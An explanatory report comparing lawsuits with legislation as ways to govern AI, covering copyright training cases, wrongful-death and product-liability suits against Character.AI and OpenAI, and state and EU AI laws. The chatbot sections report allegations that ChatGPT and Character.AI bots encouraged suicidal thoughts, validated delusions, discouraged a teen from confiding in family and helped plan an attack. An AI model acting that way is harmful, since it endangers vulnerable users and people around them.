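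The clearest change to training itself has come in music. The major record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. In late 2025 Universal settled with Udio and Warner settled with Suno, and both deals provided for new models trained on licensed music. Udio also stopped letting users download the songs they generated. Suno and Udio had little choice, because a music generator trained on recordings competes directly with the labels, as Ross competed with Westlaw, and the labels own a large share of the recordings it needs.

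Developers have also become more secretive. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, named a collection of pirated books among its training data. Its paper on Llama 2, five months later, described only a new mix of publicly available data. Fear of lawsuits is one likely reason, but companies also want to hide useful methods from competitors, and OpenAI had already withheld such details about GPT-4. Discovery can overcome some of this secrecy. It revealed Anthropic's and Meta's use of shadow libraries, and in *In re OpenAI* the plaintiffs obtained an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Litigation is no longer the only way to learn about training data, because the EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of it.

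None of this has ended unlicensed training. OpenAI and Microsoft defend it openly before Stein, and no American court seems to have ordered a company to withdraw or retrain a large language model because of copyright. Whatever the law turns out to be, the cost of a suit matters more to a small company than to a large one. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of its case, five years before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $13 billion from investors in the same week it agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion.

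## What have lawsuits over harm from chatbots changed?

Chatbot companies have changed how they treat teenagers and people in distress, sometimes within weeks of a lawsuit, though courts have settled very little so far about when the companies are liable. People who sue over conversations with a chatbot have to show that the product was defective, or that its maker was careless or dishonest, and usually that this caused a death or injury. They have no copied book to point to, as copyright owners do.

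### The claims and the defences

Most complaints combine several claims. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous and that a safer design was possible, such as a chatbot that stops a conversation about suicide and urges the user to call a helpline. Many states make this liability strict, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew or should have known about but didn't disclose. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, for example that the company released a model without proper testing. A deceptive practices claim, brought under state consumer law, concerns what the company told its customers, so a state can win one without proving that the product caused any particular death.

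Product liability also gives plaintiffs a chance of punitive damages. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that courts have awarded them against companies that knew of a risk and failed to study it adequately. These awards may partly offset the incentive that discovery gives companies to run fewer safety tests.

Online companies usually defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. This immunity fits chatbots poorly, because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.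 But the best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, doesn't support that claim, because the company didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss the case.

Free speech is a more promising defence. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed songs, films or games for a suicide or an attack. In 2002, a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired someone to stab her son. Companies also dispute causation, since courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, and deny any duty to control what their users do to others.

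### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She alleged that the app's human-like design had made her son dependent on it and that she would have kept him away from it if she had known the dangers.

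The case was strategic from the start. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that had been suing social media companies since 2021, brought it with Tech Justice Law. The Center for Humane Technology advised them on how the product worked and promoted the case to journalists and policymakers.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Her ruling is narrower than its admirers and critics sometimes suggest.

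- On speech, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". But she also let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, as the Free Speech Center reports. She could have changed her mind once she had more evidence.
- On product liability, she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".
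- On negligence, she accepted that by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- On Google, she found it plausible that the company had supplied a defective component and had known about the danger. She made no finding that either was true.

According to Rinkerman, Conway's ruling only gave Garcia time to look for evidence that a Florida court had power over the founders, and let the founders repeat their objection later. The Center for Humane Technology goes too far in claiming that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping them in the case.

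Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the line between an app's defects and its expression is nonsensical, because nobody can describe the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is strong for a feature like a chatbot's flattering tone, which is both a design choice and a form of expression, but much weaker for a time limit or a button for reporting a problem. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the government can't constitutionally require them. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, so that argument no longer works in such a broad form.

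Civil liberties groups worry about leaving chatbot output without free speech protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that a government could then ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's free speech analysis cursory. These are good reasons to treat the output as speech, but they don't show that every claim over a chatbot's design must fail. A court could protect a chatbot's political opinions and still hold its maker liable for having no safeguards for a suicidal child.

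Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. The parties announced their settlement on 7 January 2026 but kept most of its terms secret. Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and breach of California's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

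OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take that last figure as evidence that the safeguards did something, but also that the software detected danger more than 100 times and kept the conversation going.

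The same month, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against OpenAI and asked to have them coordinated with the Raines' case. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can manage discovery and decide common legal questions once. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike members of a class action. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and included twelve cases in what is now Proceeding No. 5431.

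OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it, probably because it would delay his case. The Raines had sued more than two months before the seven other plaintiffs, and Murphy's order paused every case until a new judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and the order gave it one without a hearing. The lawyers for the other plaintiffs expected to save work by sharing discovery, and they wanted consistent rulings because appeals courts had said so little about chatbots. Coordination may well help those plaintiffs as a group.

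The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request involve deaths, of people aged between 16 and 48. Only two of the eight concern minors, so the cases don't fit the common picture of a teenager harmed by a chatbot. Some surviving plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The plaintiffs generally allege that the product reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

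Plaintiffs keep filing new cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits for two adults who say they developed psychosis and for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His father asks what purpose it serves to let a chatbot engage with children at all. The claims are also becoming more varied. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how their daughter should reduce her anti-seizure medication. There seem to be no reports yet of a trial date in the coordinated proceeding or a ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective.

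### When a user harms somebody else

One of the twelve coordinated cases concerns a victim who was not the user. In August 2025 a former technology worker in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusion that she was spying on him. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a separate suit on behalf of the son's estate is also going ahead.

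The free speech and duty defences are now before a federal court in Florida. A gunman killed two men at Florida State University in April 2025, and Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack, and that OpenAI should have had a system for passing such conversations to a person who could alert the police. She also claims "negligent entrustment", which courts usually apply to people who hand something dangerous to someone unfit to use it. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

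OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

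American law generally doesn't require anyone to control a stranger or warn of a stranger's plans, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In 1976, for instance, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI can argue that it is nothing like a therapist with a list of patients. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose 100 of them were planning an attack, and an automated check caught 90 of those but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. OpenAI would have about 700,000 false alarms a week, and police couldn't investigate them all.

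But Joshi doesn't need a duty to report everyone whom software flags. She can argue that a company has a duty to make its own product reasonably safe, as Conway accepted in *Garcia*. A court could also limit any duty to warn to cases that employees have already examined. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the attacker's account and considered telling the police, but decided against it. Victims' families have sued too, and in their cases OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known of any danger.

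A judge can issue a more specific order when a plaintiff identifies a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, and says it first heard of the problem that day. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months.

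### The social media model

Lawyers are suing chatbot companies much as they sued social media companies. Thousands of plaintiffs sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications. They tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps instead of what other users posted. In November 2025 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, ruled that juries should decide whether the companies had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). The first trials were test cases, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

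The first two verdicts came a day apart in March 2026. In a suit by New Mexico's attorney general, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and imposed $375 million in penalties. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The second award is trivial for companies of that size, but if 2,000 other plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion. In August Meta settled with state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that this may have made the states more eager to sue technology companies.

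Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have some advantages over those suing social media companies. The company's own software produces the words they complain about, and they can use a chat log to show exactly what it wrote and when. Reconstructing what years of scrolling did to somebody is much harder. But a chatbot's reply looks more like speech than a notification does, so the First Amendment may matter more.

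### Florida and eight more states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly chose which features went ahead. The state relies only on Florida law and disclaims any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in state court. Stan reports that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

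Florida opens the complaint by quoting OpenAI's page about parental controls and replying "Not so." It alleges that OpenAI assures parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers when it isn't, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. If a company responds to one lawsuit by adding safety features and advertising them, the next plaintiff may therefore be able to call that advertising misleading.

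The eight states that sued on 14 October make a similar case in more detail. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states argue that OpenAI put up a façade of safety through its nonprofit origins, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and an age rating of 12 or 13 for its app. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, bad medical and tax advice, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. The states also complain about autonomous agents that break the law. A day earlier, a mother filed a separate proposed federal class action over children's data.

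Suing over deception avoids some of the hardest questions in *Garcia* and *Raine*. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading claims about a product. But OpenAI could answer a deception claim by changing its advertising and leaving ChatGPT as it is. To require changes to ChatGPT itself, the states would need the court to accept their wider claims or OpenAI to agree in a settlement.

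### What changed in the products, and when

Chatbot companies have made many changes without any final judgment against them.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces more safeguards for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | Garcia sues the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue a few days earlier |
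| August 2025 | Meta says it will train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers | Reuters reveals that Meta's internal rules allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sue in August, and the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Garcia and other parents call for regulation |
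| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, and a New York law on companion chatbots takes effect | Suits, official inquiries and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins to estimate ChatGPT users' ages | OpenAI promises this in September 2025, on the day bereaved parents address the Senate |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Seven suits in November 2025 focus on that model |

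The parental controls are the clearest effect of a lawsuit. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and launched them five weeks later, although no law required them. But the *New York Times* published a long article about Adam's death on the day the suit was filed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the suit from that of the press coverage. Regulators were also pressing OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), California's attorney general described talks with Altman and said he was encouraged by what the company had done since the suit.

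The Raines' suit is only one possible cause of OpenAI's use of age estimation. The company also faced a Senate hearing, and it wanted to give adults fewer restrictions, which required knowing who was an adult.

Character.AI made the most drastic change when it stopped open-ended chats for minors, which meant giving up part of its business. The company credited news reports and questions from regulators, and it announced the decision a day after senators introduced their bill. A defendant would be unwise to credit a lawsuit, so the company's explanation is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter. Still, *Garcia* had been pending for a year by then and had led only to smaller changes, which suggests that the threat of regulation made a difference.

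Litigation probably mattered less to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it for paying customers only because they complained. When it retired the model in 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits gave OpenAI another reason to drop GPT-4o, but companies routinely retire old models.

Meta's change came within about two weeks of the Reuters report, and no bereaved family's lawsuit over its chatbots seems to have prompted it. A damaging news story can evidently lead a company to change as quickly as a lawsuit can.

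The suits also affected legislation. The Center for Humane Technology says that seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025 and that high-profile cases like *Garcia* spurred them. The Center helped with that case, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. Garcia (2025) told senators that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and her story gave legislators a concrete example. California's law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. It also lets injured users sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't require parental controls or a ban on open-ended chats for minors, so it can't fully explain either measure.

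It is much less clear how well these changes protect people. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts, and several states allege that some of the company's safeguards are easy to get around. The changes for minors would not have helped most of the people in the first eight coordinated cases, because they were adults. OpenAI did update ChatGPT's default model for all users in October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health clinicians. It reported that the new version gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often, but these figures come from its own tests.

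## How does litigation compare with legislation and regulation?

Chatbots are a poor test of whether lawsuits work better than rules, because lawsuits, official inquiries, press reports and new laws all arrived at about the same time. Biometrics, hiring software and training data offer better comparisons, since governments differ in how they have handled each one. In these fields, lawsuits have produced more money and internal documents than rules have, but only from the companies that were sued. Statutes reach many more companies, though several have been late, weak or easy to avoid. Companies and the federal government have also gone to court to stop states from regulating AI.

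### When to rely on lawsuits

Economists usually start from Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, which compares making companies pay for harm afterwards (liability) with setting safety rules beforehand (regulation). The choice depends on four considerations:

1. Who knows more about the risk? A company usually knows its own product and what it would cost to make it safer, so it can choose sensible precautions if it has to pay for the harm. Regulation does better when officials know more than companies do, or when victims can't tell what harmed them.
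2. Could the company pay? A company with $10 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $10 million or $100 million. A safety rule applies to it however little money it has.
3. Would it escape suit? Victims may not sue if each of them has lost only a little or can't trace the cause.
4. What does the system cost to run? Regulators have to check companies that never harm anyone, while courts deal only with harm that has allegedly happened. But each court case is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar a victim receives.

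Suppose a bias audit of hiring software costs $50,000. It would prevent $400,000 of harm at an employer that screens 100,000 applicants, and $4,000 of harm at one that screens 1,000. A rule that required both employers to do an audit would waste money at the smaller one. Liability for the full harm would lead only the larger one to do an audit, which is the best result. But many applicants never learn that software turned them down. If applicants recover only 10% of their losses, an audit saves the larger employer $40,000 in damages, so it won't pay for one either.

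Neither litigation nor regulation is reliable alone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better. For example, a city could require audits from large employers, and the threat of a lawsuit would still give a small employer with an unusually risky AI tool a reason to test it.

### Biometrics in Illinois, Texas and Washington

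BIPA is also a statute, so comparing Illinois with Texas and Washington mainly shows how private enforcement differs from enforcement by officials. The Texas law, in its present form since 2009, requires companies to get consent before capturing someone's biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. The state didn't bring its first case until February 2022, when it sued Meta over Facebook's tagging feature.

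Meta settled with Texas in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. Texas has about two and a half times as many people, so the cost per resident was similar, roughly $45 in Texas and $51 in Illinois. The Texas case, which needed no class certification, took less than two and a half years, while the Illinois case took almost six. However, the Texas money went to the state, not to Facebook's users.

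The Illinois suit did much more to change Facebook than the Texas suit did. By the time Texas sued, nearly seven years after the private plaintiffs, Facebook had already accepted their settlement terms and announced that it was shutting the system down. Texas did get Meta to promise to tell the attorney general about other activities that the law might cover. Google's $1.375 billion settlement with Texas in May 2025 also covered location tracking and private browsing, and Google said it didn't have to change any products.

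A law can deter companies before anyone enforces it. When Google withheld its art-matching selfie feature from Texas in 2018, the state had never sued anyone under its biometric law. Google did offer the feature in Washington, whose 2017 law excludes data generated from photographs. There seem to be no reports of a suit by Washington's attorney general under that law. In 2023 the state passed a health privacy law that also covers biometric data and, unlike the 2017 law, lets individuals sue if they can show an injury to their business or property.

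The choice of enforcer probably matters most for small companies. An attorney general with a limited staff will pursue Meta and Google before a warehouse with a fingerprint clock, so most small offenders in Texas will escape suit, which is Shavell's third consideration. Illinois law firms have sued employers of all sizes. That gives BIPA much wider coverage, but it also leads to high legal fees, and the resulting backlash led legislators to cut the damages. Texas legislators have weakened their law too, even though it leaves enforcement to officials. Since January 2026 it has exempted most training of AI models, unless the resulting system is for identifying particular people.

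### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for unequal effects by race and sex, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021, delayed it twice and began enforcing it in July 2023.

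In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices posted by 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) reports that most employers decided the law didn't apply to them.

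The city isn't in a much better position. Its consumer agency relies on complaints and got no special powers to investigate. The law doesn't let applicants sue, and they can't complain about a tool they don't know about. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

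The threat of litigation also makes the law less effective, because an employer that publishes a low selection rate for women gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination suit. Nearly all the audits the students found showed ratios above the 80% warning line, and one possible reason is that employers with worse results kept them private. The city could encourage publication by protecting audited employers from some liability, but people harmed by a biased tool would then lose a remedy.

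Local Law 144 has brought out more information than the suit against Workday has. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024. But the law only requires employers to report unequal effects, not to remove them. Discrimination suits can end in damages or a ban on the practice, and they work best when an applicant can detect what happened. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. One applicant had discovered the problem by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview.

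### Colorado's AI law and its replacement

Colorado tried to go further than New York City. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, before it took effect.

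The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and concentrates on procedure. Companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it, and the person can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions. Someone could correct a wrong address but not the score the software derived from it.

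Individuals can't sue under Colorado's new AI law. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, explains that the attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. But in private suits under the state's older discrimination statutes, the law divides liability between the developer and the company using the software according to each one's fault, and the developer is liable only if its customer used the tool as intended. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the parties have argued for years about whether Workday can be liable at all.

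Colorado was still writing the detailed rules this autumn. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's office has kept the January compliance date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". As Crenshaw points out, such a promise doesn't bind anyone later, and Colorado gets a new attorney general in January.

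California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January. They cover only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only software that substantially replaces human judgment. In many cases the business must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision. A company can avoid the rules if an employee who understands the software's output reviews the case and makes the final decision. This would be a good outcome if employees really did review the cases, but Uber's experience in Amsterdam suggests that a regulator would have to check.

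### Training data in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts two copyright duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The companies must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, the summary names the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but doesn't have to list individual works.

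These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. That includes Chinese developers, which American authors might find hard to sue. But a novelist can't get a payment under the Act, and may not be able to tell from a summary whether a company trained its model on her novel. The American suit against Anthropic did much more for the authors it covered, who learned where the company got their books and won compensation.

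The Act also leaves the main legal question to the courts. It requires companies to respect opt-outs but doesn't settle whether the data-mining exception covers everything that happens when a company trains a chatbot. This is why *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian publisher's case at the Court of Justice, is important. An owner who thinks a company ignored an opt-out must still sue under national copyright law or hope that the European Commission acts.

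The EU wasn't much quicker than the American courts. The duties it imposed began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could fine companies for breaching them only from August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch. Models already on the market have until August 2027. In New York, the court still hadn't decided the fair use question in the Times's case against OpenAI by mid-November, after almost three years.

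### Can courts rule before it is too late?

Delay may affect who wins a lawsuit as well as when it ends. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that while a case drags on, companies, customers and investors come to depend on the disputed practice, so judges become reluctant to declare it unlawful. In the first months of 2026, the Times's suit advanced from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266. Over about the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more in AI that year than Argentina's annual output. Because fair use law gives judges a good deal of discretion, Wilf-Townsend expects them to avoid a ruling that would badly damage the industry.

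Nothing has disproved that article since it appeared in May. The September ruling against Ross Intelligence is not a counterexample, because the company had closed long before and nobody's investment depended on the result. Judge Alsup had found Anthropic liable only for its pirated library, which the company could give up without withdrawing its models.

Still, the argument probably overstates what judges fear. A judge can order a company that infringed copyright to pay without shutting it down. Anthropic easily survived a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings for copyright owners would stop AI development, because companies that expected to earn so much could find a way to pay. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs lacked evidence, not because the industry had become too big.

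Delay doesn't always help developers either. Wilf-Townsend notes, for example, that hospitals might avoid a useful AI tool because they don't know who would be liable for its mistakes. The article suggests that legislators use clearer rules, safe harbours and independent auditors, and that judges move AI cases faster instead of waiting for every possible fact. The last suggestion would require the fewest resources, but it conflicts with plaintiffs' need for discovery. If *Kadrey* had gone more slowly, the authors who sued might have had time to collect evidence of market harm.

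### Law made one case at a time

Even a quick ruling can be a bad basis for a general rule. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) examined fourteen early private suits over generative AI. Making law through lawsuits does have some advantages. A lawsuit gives the judge a specific injury to consider instead of predictions about the future, and it can draw attention to a problem and bring out information that legislators need.

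Litigation can produce poor rules because the facts of one case may be unusual. Getty's American complaint against Stability AI included a generated picture of two footballers with an unnaturally bent leg, merged arms and a blurred Getty watermark. A judge might react to the picture's ugliness, which has little to do with copyright, and then announce a rule that applies to quite different images. Later judges may also extend an early decision too far. Solow-Niederman illustrated this danger with *Ross* two years before the appeal ruling, because a dispute over legal headnotes and a search engine could influence what happens to chatbots.

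The appeal judges seem to have been aware of the risk, since they distinguished Ross's software from generative AI. Solow-Niederman recommends such narrow rulings for new technologies. They let courts wait to see how the technology develops, but they worsen the delay that worries Wilf-Townsend, because they leave everyone else's questions for later cases and so can't give companies early certainty.

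Another concern is that a few courts and a few kinds of plaintiff have too much influence. Most of the fourteen suits were in northern California, and Jamison and Chelle (2026) report in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that AI cases are still concentrated in California and New York. The concentration in a few courts may matter less than it seems, since Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same district and disagreed in rulings issued within two days of each other. A bigger problem is that authors and large companies can afford to sue, while people with small or shared losses often can't. Solow-Niederman therefore suggests making it easier for more kinds of people to bring cases.

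A defendant can also avoid giving information. When OpenAI tried to move Mark Walters's libel suit to federal court, the judge ordered it to name the members of the company behind it, which would have revealed more about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI instead let the case return to state court.

Legislatures have an important advantage over courts because they can make a strict new rule apply from the following year. A court usually applies its ruling to what the defendant has already done, so a judge may hesitate to announce a strict new rule that the defendant couldn't have known about.

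### Are legislatures any better?

Supporters of litigation can reply that legislators are often slow too, and that good rules are hard to write for a technology that changes so quickly. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared during the EU's negotiations. Jamison and Chelle argue that judge-made law can adapt gradually, whereas detailed statutes may soon be out of date. Megan Garcia was able to sue Character.AI under existing negligence law.

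Passing a statute also doesn't end the lobbying. Colorado's first act never applied to anyone. The EU has postponed the AI Act's strictest duties, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of products such as machinery and medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready.

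Wilf-Townsend's argument about reliance applies to legislatures as well. As an industry grows, it employs more people and can spend more on lobbying, so legislators who wait may find it harder to impose strict rules. But judges have to decide the cases that reach them, while a legislature can leave a bill in committee indefinitely.

### Lawsuits against AI laws

Companies can also use strategic litigation against the laws meant to restrain them. On 9 April 2026 xAI, SpaceX's AI division, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act. It argued that the act's rules on discrimination would force developers to make their models express the state's views, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also claimed that the act violated due process and equal protection, and interfered with trade between states.

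The federal government joined xAI's side about two weeks later. The act exempted AI that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the Justice Department objected that it therefore permitted some forms of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that this was the first time the Trump administration had gone to court against a state's AI law.

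No judge ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might change the act. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for any violation occurring up to two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. The legislature replaced the act less than three weeks later. The suit may have strengthened the act's opponents, but it probably wasn't the main reason the act was replaced. Colorado's governor had wanted changes since signing the act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

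Colorado's attorney general is preparing to enforce the new AI act from January. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as still suspended in October, but the April order concerned the old act. xAI would have to adapt its case to challenge the new one. The new act's duties to give notices and explanations look less vulnerable to a free speech claim than the old act's duty to prevent discrimination.

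Lawsuits challenging state AI laws have had mixed results in California. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the state's laws on election deepfakes after challenges by X, the satirist Christopher Kohls and others. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, but in March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

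### Federal preemption

President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding and set up a task force to sue over their AI laws. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees the Justice Department's part in the Colorado case as consistent with that order and with a legislative framework the administration published in March 2026.

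An executive order can't by itself displace a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. Two proposals this year would have combined preemption with new federal duties:

- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would prevent states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.
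- In September senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. It would also override state AI laws.

Neither seems to have become law.

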